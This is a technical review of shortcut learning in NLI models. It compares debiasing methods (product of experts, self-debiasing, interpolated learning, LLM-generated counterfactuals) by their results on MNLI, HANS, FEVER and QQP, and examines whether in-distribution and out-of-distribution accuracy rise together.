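The bias model in *Learning from Others' Mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) is weak because it is small. It is a version of TinyBERT with 4 million parameters, compared with BERT's 110 million, trained on the full training set. It scored 67% on MNLI. On HANS, it got 99.8% of the entailed items right but only 0.4% of the non-entailed ones.

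Sanh and colleagues examined 1,000 training items on which TinyBERT was confidently wrong. It predicted "contradiction" on 46% of them, nearly always when the hypothesis contained a negation, and "entailment" on another 51%, mostly when the premise and hypothesis shared many words. For example, it predicted that a premise about conservatives entailed "Democrats concede that some safety net may be necessary". TinyBERT had learned two well-known shortcuts without the researchers specifying either one.

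Product of experts with TinyBERT raised BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed HANS items from 26.7% to 56.4%, but accuracy on the entailed ones fell from 98.1% to 81.1%. To recover ordinary accuracy, they added the ordinary loss with a weight of 0.3:

loss = −log p̂_y − 0.3 log p_y,

where p̂ is the product of the two models' probabilities and p is the main model's own. MNLI accuracy rose from 81.4% to 83.3%, and accuracy on the non-entailed items fell to 41.4%. On SQuAD the added loss improved both scores, from 83.1 to 86.5 F1 on the ordinary test and from 54.9 to 56.8 on Adversarial SQuAD. Ordinary training gave 88.7 and 54.0, so some of the loss remained.

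The bias model has to stay weak. When it had 41 million parameters, the main model scored 28% on MNLI, which is worse than guessing. The main model got 97% of the non-entailed HANS items right but only 3% of the entailed ones. A strong bias model solves most items, so the main model learns mainly from the items the bias model gets wrong. Here the main model had apparently learned to contradict the bias model.

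Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, did without a separate model. They attached a small classifier to the third of BERT's twelve layers, because early layers mainly encode words and grammar. This bias classifier and the main model train together and set each other's item weights:

- The main model's weight for an item is 1 − b_y if b_y is above 0.8, and 1 otherwise.
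- The bias classifier's weight is p_y if p_y is below 0.5, and 1 otherwise.

The main model thus keeps full weight on every item that the bias classifier does not solve with high confidence. The second rule stops the bias classifier from learning items that the main model still finds hard. One such item is the contradiction between "his knees were bothering him" and "He was in tip-top condition". The rule reduced the bias classifier's probability for the correct label from 0.77 to 0. Dropping the rule lowered the main model's MNLI accuracy from 83.2% to 81.5% and its HANS score from 71.2% to 64.6%.

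Ghaddar and colleagues also added random noise to the third layer's representations, with the most noise on the words that most influenced the bias classifier. Without the noise, MNLI accuracy was 0.5 points higher and the HANS score was 2.6 points lower.

### How much ordinary accuracy the three methods lose

The table shows BERT's ordinary accuracy, in percent, with ordinary training and then with each method. The change is in brackets. The QQP figures are those that Ghaddar and colleagues list.

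| Bias model and training method | MNLI | FEVER | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small sample, reweighting | 84.5 → 81.4 (−3.1) | 85.6 → 87.2 (+1.6) | – |
| Small sample, reweighting, annealing | 84.5 → 82.3 (−2.2) | 85.6 → 87.1 (+1.5) | 91.0 → 85.2 (−5.8) |
| Small sample, product of experts | 84.5 → 80.7 (−3.8) | 85.6 → 85.4 (−0.2) | – |
| Small sample, product of experts, annealing | 84.5 → 81.9 (−2.6) | 85.6 → 85.9 (+0.3) | – |
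| Small sample, confidence regularization | 84.5 → 83.9 (−0.6) | 85.6 → 87.9 (+2.3) | – |
| Small sample, confidence regularization, annealing | 84.5 → 84.3 (−0.2) | 85.6 → 87.6 (+2.0) | 91.0 → 89.0 (−2.0) |
| TinyBERT, product of experts | 84.5 → 81.4 (−3.2) | 85.6 → 82.0 (−3.6) | – |
| TinyBERT, product of experts and ordinary loss | 84.5 → 83.3 (−1.2) | 85.6 → 85.3 (−0.3) | – |
| Early layers | 84.5 → 83.2 (−1.3) | 85.6 → 86.9 (+1.3) | 91.0 → 90.2 (−0.8) |

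These are the corresponding challenge-set scores:

| Bias model and training method | HANS | FEVER-Symmetric | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small sample, reweighting | 61.5 → 68.6 | 63.1 → 65.6 | – |
| Small sample, reweighting, annealing | 61.5 → 69.7 | 63.1 → 65.5 | 33.5 → 57.4 |
| Small sample, product of experts | 61.5 → 68.5 | 63.1 → 65.3 | – |
| Small sample, product of experts, annealing | 61.5 → 66.8 | 63.1 → 65.8 | – |
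| Small sample, confidence regularization | 61.5 → 67.7 | 63.1 → 66.1 | – |
| Small sample, confidence regularization, annealing | 61.5 → 67.1 | 63.1 → 66.0 | 33.5 → 43.0 |
| TinyBERT, product of experts | 62.4 → 68.8 | 55.1 → 60.0 | – |
| TinyBERT, product of experts and ordinary loss | 62.4 → 67.9 | 55.1 → 57.9 | – |
| Early layers | 62.4 → 71.2 | 55.1 → 63.8 | 33.5 → 46.5 |

Confidence regularization with annealing nearly avoids the loss on MNLI, much as it did with a known shortcut. Several methods improve accuracy on FEVER, though the different label proportions in its development set may explain some of the gain. The FEVER-Symmetric gains are not comparable across the table because Ghaddar and colleagues used version 1 of the test, while the baseline and comparison figures of Utama and colleagues are consistent with version 2.

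### Interpolated learning

Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, keep the agreeing items at full weight and weaken the shortcut inside them. They treat training items that TinyBERT gets right as agreeing and the rest as conflicting. During training, they mix the main model's representation f(x) of each agreeing item x with that of a random conflicting item x′ that has the same label:

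z = (1 − λ) f(x) + λ f(x′), with λ drawn evenly from 0 to 0.5.

A simplified case shows why this could work. Suppose that the final classifier is linear, that real evidence adds r to the correct label's score on both items, and that the shortcut adds s on the agreeing item and subtracts s on the conflicting one. The mixed item's score is

(1 − λ)(r + s) + λ(r − s) = r + (1 − 2λ)s.

The real evidence has full weight, and the shortcut has half as much on average. Because λ never exceeds 0.5, the shortcut never points to the wrong label on a mixed item, so training does not reward the model for learning the reverse of the shortcut. Drawing λ from 0 to 1 gave worse results.

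Korakakis and colleagues ran the earlier methods again alongside their own, with five runs each:

| Method | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.9 | 62.4 | 88.4 | 55.9 | 90.2 | 33.8 |
| TinyBERT bias model (Sanh and colleagues) | 83.8 | 71.8 | 85.6 | 62.1 | 88.3 | 53.2 |
| Confidence regularization, known shortcut | 84.7 | 71.9 | 87.1 | 62.4 | 89.8 | 52.7 |
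| Interpolated learning | 84.6 | 75.6 | 87.8 | 68.7 | 89.8 | 56.9 |

Interpolated learning loses 0.3 to 0.6 points of ordinary accuracy but has the highest score on every challenge set. It also helped when the researchers removed the MNLI training items that support the overlap and negation shortcuts. Ordinary training on the remaining items scored 58.9% on MNLI and 54.3% on HANS, while interpolated learning scored 65.3% and 71.9%.

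The HANS scores combine entailed and non-entailed items, so they may hide a loss on the entailed ones. The reported advantage of interpolated learning on noisy data is also hard to trust. In that experiment, giving wrong labels to 5% of the MNLI training items reduced the accuracy of ordinary training from 84.9% to 41.8%, a much larger drop than so few wrong labels should cause.

### Counterfactuals written by a language model

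Román Jaimes (2025) changed the training data instead, in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*. A small ELECTRA model scored 89.4% on SNLI when given both sentences and 61.6% when given only the hypothesis, so the cues that Gururangan's and Poliak's groups found in 2018 are still strong enough to explain much of the score.

To find the cues, Román Jaimes ranked word pairs w for each label l by

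log(count(w, l)) × log(P(l | w) / P(l)).

Taking the logarithm of the count keeps common phrases from dominating the list. With the plain count, "in the" ranked first for contradiction, although only 42% of the hypotheses containing it were contradictions. With the logarithm, the top phrase was "nobody is", and 100% of the hypotheses containing it were contradictions.

GPT-5-mini then rewrote the premises of items containing these cues so that the label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. For example, adding "inside" to a premise about two boys on a trampoline turns "The boys are outside" into a contradiction. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked each rewrite, and both had to accept it. This gave 14,631 training items and an edited version of each.

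The ELECTRA model, already trained on SNLI, was then trained further in one of two ways. Naive fine-tuning used only the originals and their edits. Balanced sampling added an equal number of ordinary SNLI items, randomly selected again for each of the three passes.

| Training | SNLI | Edited set, accuracy | Edited set, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| Naive fine-tuning | 84.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
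| Balanced sampling | 88.4% | 90.3% | 81.0% |

Balanced sampling reduced the loss from 5.3 points to 1.0 without reducing consistency. Román Jaimes attributes the larger loss to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network learned before. Another possible explanation is that the model learns to answer "neutral" too rarely. No edited item is neutral, so neutral items make up a sixth of the naive training data, compared with a third of SNLI. Balanced sampling raises the share to a quarter. Accuracy for each label would help to separate the two explanations.

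The gain in consistency is weak evidence of a general improvement, because the same language model wrote both the training and test edits, and did so for many of the same cues. The test also has only 468 pairs.

### What happens when edits miss a shortcut

Edits can remove only the shortcuts that they change. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) studies the consequences in a simple model with one source of real evidence and several independent shortcuts. The best classifier gives each feature the weight log(q / (1 − q)), where q is the share of training items on which the feature points to the correct label. Edits that randomise a shortcut reduce its weight to zero.

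Suppose the real evidence is right on 90% of items, shortcut A on 92% and shortcut B on 75%. Their weights are 2.20, 2.44 and 1.10. Any two of them outweigh the third, so the classifier takes a majority vote and is right on 95.1% of ordinary items.

Suppose that edits randomise only B. The classifier then follows A whenever A and the evidence disagree, and ordinary accuracy falls to 92%. It now misclassifies items on which A is wrong but the evidence and B are right, which it used to classify correctly. If edits randomise A as well, the classifier uses only the evidence and scores 90%. No training method could recover the 5.1 points it has lost without using a shortcut.

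Checking the edits matters more when they don't cover every shortcut. An edit that changes the correct answer but keeps the old label trains the classifier to rely less on the real evidence. In the same example, if the edits cover both shortcuts, the real evidence always outweighs the shortcuts as long as fewer than 50% of the accepted edits have this fault. If the edits don't cover shortcut B, the limit falls to 19%.

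In simulations with three or five shortcuts, Alavi found that accuracy on each group of items rose or fell as the theory predicts in 99.4% of cases. Neural networks trained on images showed the same pattern. Removing one shortcut lowered accuracy on some groups, but accuracy on the worst group did not fall as the edits covered more shortcuts. Fully generated edits gave better results than ordinary training on five of six benchmarks, but worse results than exact edits.

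### Should training data be balanced or made more biased?

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that cleaning a dataset cannot remove every shortcut without also removing useful information. In their example training set, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorise the word pairs, and will then classify "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good".

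Balancing word pairs too would remove useful information, because "not good" would have to be positive half the time and a model could learn nothing from the phrase. More generally, if the longest text has n words, balancing every combination of up to n words removes all information about the labels. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate degree of balancing removes all the shortcuts and keeps enough of the signal.

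They also doubt that researchers should remove every such pattern. People often leave things unsaid, and readers fill the gaps with what is usually true, for instance by assuming that someone who receives a gift is happy. A model trained on perfectly balanced data would not learn such assumptions.

Their empirical evidence is that filtered datasets did not stay difficult for long. Scores rose from 47% to 93% on HellaSWAG, which asks for the most likely continuation of a text, and from 79% to 90% on WinoGrande. But the models may have improved through real ability as well as new shortcuts. The logical argument is stronger, though it rules out only a complete solution. They accept that balancing removes some shortcuts and can improve generalisation. Adding PAWS pairs to QQP, for example, improved BERT's generalisation with no loss of ordinary accuracy.

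Reif and Schwartz (2023) argue in *Fighting Bias with Bias* that if shortcuts always remain, cleaning the data only makes them harder to see. They therefore recommend training models on items where the shortcut gives the right answer and testing them on items where it gives the wrong one. They propose this as a way to test training methods and do not recommend collecting biased data.

In one version, they grouped items by their representations in a RoBERTa model and counted an item as conflicting if its label was in the minority in its group. They then trained a larger RoBERTa model on the agreeing items, 79% of MNLI's training set:

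| Training data | MNLI | Conflicting MNLI items | HANS, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 90.4% | 71.9% | 56.5% |
| Random 79% | 90.3% | 71.9% | 55.7% |
| Agreeing items only | 88.4% | 50.5% | 2.9% |

The 88.4% is an average over three ways of finding the agreeing items. Since the random sample did no harm, the harm must come from leaving out the conflicting items. Without them, the model lost almost all of its ability to reject false HANS hypotheses, while its ordinary accuracy fell by only two points.

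Debiasing could not make up for the absence of conflicting items from the training data. The shallow-model method of Utama and colleagues, with reweighting, raised accuracy on conflicting items from 50.5% to 50.7% on MNLI and from 31.3% to 33.1% on QQP. Reweighting works by giving conflicting items more weight, so the training data must contain some. Restoring 20% of the removed items closed about half the gap, but the model did not match its original score even when 70% were restored.

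These results support collecting counterexamples as much as improving training methods. Reif and Schwartz used a model to select the test items, so some may be mislabelled, as with adversarial filtering. Such errors could lower all the scores on conflicting items but would not explain the collapse on HANS, whose labels come from templates.

### Which methods avoid the loss

On MNLI, two methods that don't require the shortcut to be specified nearly avoid the loss. Confidence regularization with a shallow model and annealing loses 0.2 points, and interpolated learning loses 0.3. On FEVER, several methods raise accuracy in their authors' own experiments, but every method in the table from Korakakis and colleagues lowers it. On QQP, all of them lose accuracy. Interpolated learning loses the least, 0.4 points, but it scores 56.9% on PAWS, where always answering "not a duplicate" would score 72%.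 On SNLI, balanced sampling limits the loss to one point in a single reported comparison.

The baselines are nearly identical on MNLI, so the drops in accuracy there are roughly comparable. They differ more on FEVER, where ordinary training reached 85.6% in the older papers and 88.4% in the 2025 one. Results can also vary when different researchers implement the same method. With TinyBERT as the bias model, Sanh and colleagues report a drop of 0.3 points on FEVER after adding the ordinary training loss, while Korakakis and colleagues report a drop of 2.8 points for their version.

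The papers also differ in how they chose their settings. Utama and colleagues used only training data. Ghaddar and colleagues used the challenge sets. They acknowledge that this is not ideal and cite Sanh and colleagues as having done the same. They limited the advantage this gave them by using one configuration for all three tasks. Korakakis and colleagues do not describe a selection rule. Given these differences, the early-layer method's lead over the shallow model on HANS, 71.2% against 69.7%, is too small to show that it is better. Scores can also vary by more than that between runs. In *UNMASK*, product of experts averaged 63.8% on HANS over three runs, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points.

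## Do models that score higher on ordinary tests also generalise better?

Models that score higher on ordinary tests often generalise better too. Across many image classifiers and question-answering models, ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy on data from new sources almost exactly. Yet debiasing methods usually raise challenge-set scores while lowering ordinary accuracy. These findings are compatible because whether the two scores rise together or move in opposite directions depends on how the new data differ and which models one compares.

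### An example with two features

Suppose each item has one of two labels and offers two pieces of evidence, a cue and the content. The cue, such as a negation word, points to the correct label on 90% of training items, and the content, as far as the model can extract it, does so on 80%. The two are independent given the label. On a challenge set, the cue points to the correct label on only 10% of items.

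| Cue | Content | Share of ordinary items | Share of challenge items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 72% | 8% |
| Right | Wrong | 18% | 2% |
| Wrong | Right | 8% | 72% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 18% |

When the cue and the content indicate different labels on ordinary items, the cue is right more than twice as often. The classifier with the highest ordinary test accuracy therefore follows the cue. It scores 90% on the ordinary test and 10% on the challenge set, while a classifier that uses only the content scores 80% on both.

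Between these extremes, a model might follow the cue in a share q of the disagreements. Its accuracy, in percent, is then

ordinary: 80 + 10q; challenge: 80 − 70q.

Each point gained on the ordinary test comes with a loss of seven points on the challenge set. But under a milder shift, where the cue is still right on 85% of the new items, the model that follows the cue scores 85% on them and beats the content-only model on both tests. Higher ordinary test scores go with lower scores on the new items only when the cue becomes less reliable than the content.

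The trade-off also disappears if the model gets better at extracting content. If its reading of the content is right 95% of the time, following that reading is the best policy on both tests and scores 95% on each. But a second cue can bring the trade-off back. If two independent cues are each right on 90% of ordinary items, the best classifier for the ordinary test takes a majority vote, so the cues overrule the content when they agree with each other. It scores 98.1% on the ordinary test, but only 18.1% if both cues reverse.

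### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared ordinary and out-of-distribution accuracy in more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers. They trained models of many kinds on the same data, tested each on both distributions and plotted one accuracy against the other. On many pairs of datasets the points lay close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b.

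Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It turns 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2, so it stretches the scale near 100%, where each further point is harder to gain. If a = 1 and b = −0.5, a model with 84.1% ordinary accuracy scores 69.1% on the new data, and one with 97.7% scores 93.3%. The second model is more accurate on both, and its accuracy drops less.

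For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the line explained 99.7% of the variance in accuracy on a newly collected version of the test set. For satellite images from later years, it explained 98.4%. On CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data changed its accuracy on both test sets, but the model stayed on the line.

One exception was Camelyon17, in which a model decides whether an image of lymph node tissue from a breast cancer patient contains a tumour. The out-of-distribution images come from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the ordinary test scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from the new hospital.

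Miller and colleagues show mathematically how a line can arise. In their simplest case, linear classifiers separate two clouds of normally distributed points, and the shift moves the clouds in a random direction. With many dimensions, that direction probably has little to do with any feature a particular classifier relies on. But the line can break down if an adversary who knows the classifiers chooses the direction. Challenge set builders are in much the same position, since they choose items they expect existing models to fail.

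### What studies of language tasks found

The evidence for question answering resembles that for images. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) reports that models' SQuAD scores predicted their scores on new test sets well, even when the passages came from other sources. People scored much higher on the new sets than the models' trend would predict, so the new questions were not simply impossible to answer.

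*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison to over 350 models and 15 datasets besides SQuAD. Fine-tuned models with quite different architectures followed the same trend. Models trained with two methods designed to improve robustness did too, so their out-of-distribution accuracy was no higher than their SQuAD scores predicted.

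Models that answered without fine-tuning, with or without examples in the prompt, lay well above the trend. The best model that learned from examples in its prompt did about as well on the other datasets as the model with the highest SQuAD score, although it scored more than 10 points lower on SQuAD. When Awadalla and colleagues increased the number of SQuAD examples used to fine-tune GPT-type models from 16 to 1,024, the models' advantage over the trend shrank.

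For sentence classification, the evidence is more mixed. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) reports a linear relation between MNLI and SNLI accuracy in models fine-tuned on MNLI. *GLUE-X* (2022), which covers a range of language understanding tasks, found a linear relation overall, but the relation was extremely weak for two paraphrase datasets, including Quora Question Pairs. Debiasing methods were also least able to preserve ordinary accuracy on Quora Question Pairs.

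Researchers can check for a linear relation between ordinary and out-of-distribution accuracy without labelling the new data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) compares how often pairs of models give the same answer on each distribution. When the two accuracies followed a line, agreement followed nearly the same one, and when the accuracy relation was weak, so was the agreement relation. This check could mislead on a set like HANS, because two models that both answer "entailment" nearly every time agree on almost all the non-entailed items while getting them wrong.

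### When the relation reverses

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argue that earlier studies missed negative relations because they sampled too few kinds of model. They returned to Camelyon17 with ten networks that the dataset's creators had trained from different random seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each network, using ten seeds and one to ten passes over the data, which gave 1,000 models.

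To get models that relied on a wider range of features, they also trained 24 last layers at a time with an extra term in the loss:

loss = classification loss + λ Σ ∇gᵢ(h) · ∇gⱼ(h).

Here h is the fixed network's output for an image, and ∇gᵢ(h) shows which changes in h would most increase the top score of classifier i. The sum runs over all pairs of classifiers and all training images. The sum is large when two classifiers are sensitive to the same features, so training pushes them to rely on different ones.

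For nearly all ten networks, when the number of training passes was varied, accuracy on data from the new hospital fell as ordinary accuracy rose, although the range of ordinary accuracy was narrow. Across the more diverse models, accuracy on the new hospital's data clearly rose at first and then fell as ordinary accuracy increased.

Teney and colleagues then plotted only the ordinary models trained for ten passes, with all ten networks on one plot. The falling lines disappeared and the points formed a vertical band. Wenzel and colleagues had seen the same band in a large 2022 study and reported no trade-off on any dataset. They varied the architecture, but different architectures often learn similar features from the same data.

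Five more datasets gave these results:

| Task | What differs out of distribution | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Sort abstracts of research papers into 172 categories | Time period | Clear trade-off |
| Tell two types of bird apart | The usual backgrounds of the two types are swapped | Clear trade-off |
| Detect toxic comments | Accuracy on the worst group | Trade-off after fine-tuning, minimal when only the last layer is trained |
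| Classify yearbook portraits as male or female | Time period | Mostly positive, with a small trade-off among the best models |
| Predict whether a patient will return to hospital | Time period | Mostly positive |

Teney and colleagues count the first four as inverse relationships, but the evidence from the portraits is weak. For the birds, out-of-distribution accuracy means accuracy on the combination of label and background on which the model does worst. For the comments, it means the same for label and topic. The shortcut usually fails on these combinations, so the two tests are close to challenge sets. The abstracts are the best evidence that a trade-off can also arise from ordinary change over time.

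### The NLI case

Teney and colleagues also found inverse relations in other researchers' tables. Their NLI example comes from Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized but not Robust?*, who compared five ways of training RoBERTa with SNLI as the main dataset. The best method out of distribution was the worst on SNLI. Teney and colleagues describe this as a clear inverse pattern on three benchmarks, but averaging the published scores for each benchmark separately gives a different picture:

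| Training data or method | SNLI | Diagnostic items | Stress tests | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.6 | 62.0 | 77.1 | 46.1 |
| SNLI and MNLI | 87.8 | 62.4 | 77.1 | 50.8 |
| SNLI with randomly edited copies | 87.2 | 62.2 | 76.9 | 50.7 |
| Learned-mixin debiasing | 81.8 | 62.4 | 76.9 | 51.2 |
| SNLI filtered with AFLite | 62.6 | 62.0 | 76.9 | 59.6 |

Scores hardly change on the stress tests or on the diagnostic items, which test knowledge, logic and sentence structure. Only HANS scores improve as SNLI accuracy falls. These gains are not proportional to the SNLI losses, since three of the methods gain about 5 points on HANS but lose between 2 and 8 points on SNLI.

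The last row probably exaggerates the loss. Its 62.6% matches the score that Le Bras and colleagues reported for their strictly filtered version of SNLI, whose test items were also filtered. One of the scores behind its HANS average, 46.3% on the subsequence items, matches their result for a milder filter. If both figures come from their paper, the row combines two models, and 62.6% is not accuracy on the ordinary SNLI test.

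### Rising, vertical, flat and falling lines

Teney and colleagues connect the shape of the plot to the size of the shift. With ordinary accuracy on the horizontal axis, they distinguish these main patterns:

- **Rising line.** The shift is mild, and most of what helps on the ordinary test also helps on the new data.
- **Vertical line.** Models with the same ordinary accuracy differ on the new data. This is underspecification: the training data do not determine which features a model should use. In the two-feature example, it would happen if cue and content were each right on 90% of ordinary items. Following either one would score 90%, but on the challenge set one model would score 10% and the other 90%.
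- **Flat line at a low level.** The shift is so severe that nothing the models learned is of use on the new data.
- **Falling line.** The most accurate model on the ordinary test is not the most accurate on the new data. This is misspecification: training for ordinary accuracy rewards a feature that misleads elsewhere, as the cue does when it is right 90% of the time and the content 80%.

Some plots show no clear pattern, which they also attribute to underspecification.

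HANS can produce all four lines, depending on which models one compares. These are results from earlier experiments on its non-entailed items:

| Models compared | MNLI accuracy | HANS, non-entailed | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four types of model in 2019 | 67% to 84% | Mostly below 10% | Flat |
| 100 runs of BERT | 83.6% to 84.8% | 5% to 55% (overlap items) | Vertical |
| BERT with ordinary training, then with product of experts and TinyBERT | 84.5%, then 81.4% | 26.7%, then 56.4% | Falling |
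| BERT, then a larger RoBERTa model | 84%, then 90.4% | 12%, then 56.5% | Rising |

The last two rows fit the two-feature example. A debiasing method changes how much the model relies on the cue, while better pretraining probably improves the content it can extract. The comparison between BERT and RoBERTa is rough because it combines results from different papers.

Accuracy on ordinary and shifted tests may also rise together because the benchmark does not test reliance on shortcuts. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive conditions under which a shift reveals this reliance, and show that the two accuracies should not have a strong positive correlation when those conditions hold. Most of the popular benchmarks they examined do have such a correlation. A method that removes a shortcut would probably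 show little benefit on these benchmarks, because the shortcut still works there.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can also be enough to make the relation between ordinary test accuracy and generalisation negative.

### Falling lines inside a rising one

A positive correlation between ordinary and out-of-distribution accuracy on a whole test set can hide a negative one on part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such parts in several benchmarks. For each benchmark, they trained between several hundred and 4,200 models and recorded which out-of-distribution items each model got right. They then used an algorithm to choose a subset of a given size that made the correlation as low as possible.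 They measured the final correlation on models that were not used to choose the items.

This table shows the largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower:

| Dataset | Out-of-distribution items | Largest subset with a negative relation |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | 52,823 | 25,000 |
| Wildlife photographs | 6,122 | 1,500 |
| Objects in different artistic styles | 3,929 | 250 |

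The correlation was 0.86 on the full set of X-rays but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 X-rays. For the toxic comments, the only text dataset, the relation across 710 models ranging from BERT to GPT-2 was negative on nearly half the items.

An algorithm that searches for negative correlations will tend to find some, so the controls matter. On random subsets, the correlation stayed positive. On the items that models most often got wrong, it was near zero, so difficulty or mislabelling alone does not explain the reversal. The reversal was weaker but still present when the models used for choosing the subset and for testing had different architectures. In the X-ray subset, 39% of images had no medical finding, against 38% overall, so a change in label frequencies does not explain the reversal there. These results make shortcuts a plausible cause, but the algorithm does not identify them.

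### Does the relation hold for large language models?

For pretraining, there is strong evidence of a positive relation. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, analysed more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. They measured loss instead of accuracy. Loss is low when a model gives the correct text a high probability. The losses on two datasets x and y followed the curve

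L_y ≈ K × (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y,

where E_x and E_y are the lowest losses a model could reach with the given pretraining data, and K and κ are fitted constants. A model with a lower loss on general text also had a lower loss on the correct answers to test questions.

Changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially, while changing the model size or replacing a transformer with Mamba, a very different architecture, barely moved it. The tests included HellaSwag and WinoGrande, whose creators used adversarial filtering, so even tests selected to be hard for models can follow the general trend. But a lower loss does not guarantee more correct answers. On one set of science questions, the Mamba models followed the curve without ever doing better than guessing.

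*ThinkBench* (2025) reports a similar pattern for accuracy. All the models it covers did worse on rewritten versions of reasoning tests than on the originals, but larger models scored higher and their scores fell less.

When a single model is fine-tuned, however, its ordinary accuracy often rises while its out-of-distribution accuracy falls. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers, and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own good answers. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) reports that ordinary accuracy rose throughout supervised fine-tuning, while out-of-distribution accuracy peaked early, for example a fifth of the way through, and then declined. Reinforcement learning restored out-of-distribution accuracy but somewhat reduced ordinary accuracy. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) describes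 the same early peak in a Llama model, whose ordinary test loss was still improving as its out-of-distribution accuracy fell.

*WinDOM* (2026) reports results on a different task, finding the right place to click on a screen. Over 1,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning, a 2-billion-parameter model improved from 70.0% to 82.1% on the ordinary test but lost out-of-distribution accuracy. Starting reinforcement learning after 100 steps of initial training instead of 900 lowered ordinary accuracy by 3 to 4 points. In the best configuration, the early start reached peaks of 55.9% and 54.5% on two out-of-distribution tests, higher than any comparable checkpoint with the late start. These peaks are somewhat optimistic because each is the highest score among many checkpoints on the test itself.

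The loss during fine-tuning is not inevitable. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) limits how much fine-tuning changes part of the pretrained weights' structure. After further training with reinforcement learning, this method gave the best average accuracy on both ordinary and out-of-distribution reasoning tests for two of the three models studied, and the best results on most measures for the third.

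Pretrained models that score higher on ordinary tests therefore tend to generalise better, but as a single model is fine-tuned, its generalisation can get worse while its ordinary test score rises. Most of these experiments involve mathematics, reasoning or screen images, so they do not show how large the effect is for NLI.

### Choosing a model by ordinary accuracy

Developers commonly keep the checkpoint or settings with the highest accuracy on held-out ordinary items. This also selects a good model for new data if the line rises, but is no better than chance if the line is vertical. If the line falls, it favours models that do worse on new data. In the two-feature example, a developer would prefer the model that scores 90% and 10% to the one that scores 80% on both.

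The same rule can prevent researchers from finding a trade-off. Teney and colleagues criticise a study of image models that kept only those with the highest ordinary accuracy, and another in which every method had reached 98% to 99% before the comparison began. Neither study could have found a method that gives up some ordinary accuracy for better generalisation.

Ordinary scores can also be a poor guide to how well a model will do after more training. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found that a model's score after supervised fine-tuning often did not predict its mathematics score after reinforcement learning. The loss on held-out reasoning examples and the share of problems the model solves at least once in many attempts were better predictors, increasing the explained share of variance by up to 0.5.

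Teney and colleagues recommend tracking performance on several distributions. A developer can save checkpoints throughout training, decide in advance how much ordinary test accuracy to give up, and use an out-of-distribution development set to choose among the checkpoints within that limit. The final test should use a different challenge set from the one used for development.

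## Does a gain on one challenge set carry over to others?

A gain on one challenge set often does not carry over to others. Methods that raise BERT's score on HANS, for example, tend to leave its scores on other NLI challenge sets unchanged or slightly lower. A higher score on one set shows only that the model gives the shortcut's answer less often. The model may have learned to compare the two sentences, but it may also have learned the opposite rule or moved to another shortcut. For example, a program that rejects every hypothesis made only of words from the premise would get all the non-entailed HANS items right. Other test sets can help tell these explanations apart, because better understanding should also help on items where the opposite rule or the other shortcut fails.

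### Learning the opposite rule

*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* gives an extreme example from visual question answering. The researchers made an ordinary model discard its highest-scoring answer and give the next one. Accuracy on the yes/no questions of the VQA-CP challenge set rose from 43% to 82%, because answers that are common in its training data are rare in its test set. On held-out training items, overall accuracy fell from 65% to 31%.

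Debiasing can have a milder effect of this kind. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, trained BERT on MNLI and compared ways of reducing its reliance on word overlap. One was product of experts with TinyBERT as the bias model. Another was continued training on 66,000 "forgettable" items, which a simple word-based model never learned or learned and then forgot. They also tested on WANLI, an NLI dataset that GPT-3 generated and crowd workers filtered. The table gives accuracy in percent.

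| Training | MNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed | HANS average | WANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2 | 98.5 | 29.3 | 63.9 | 56.9 |
| Forgettable items | 82.7 | 91.8 | 55.9 | 73.8 | 59.0 |
| Product of experts | 80.0 | 71.6 | 62.2 | 66.9 | 71.6 |

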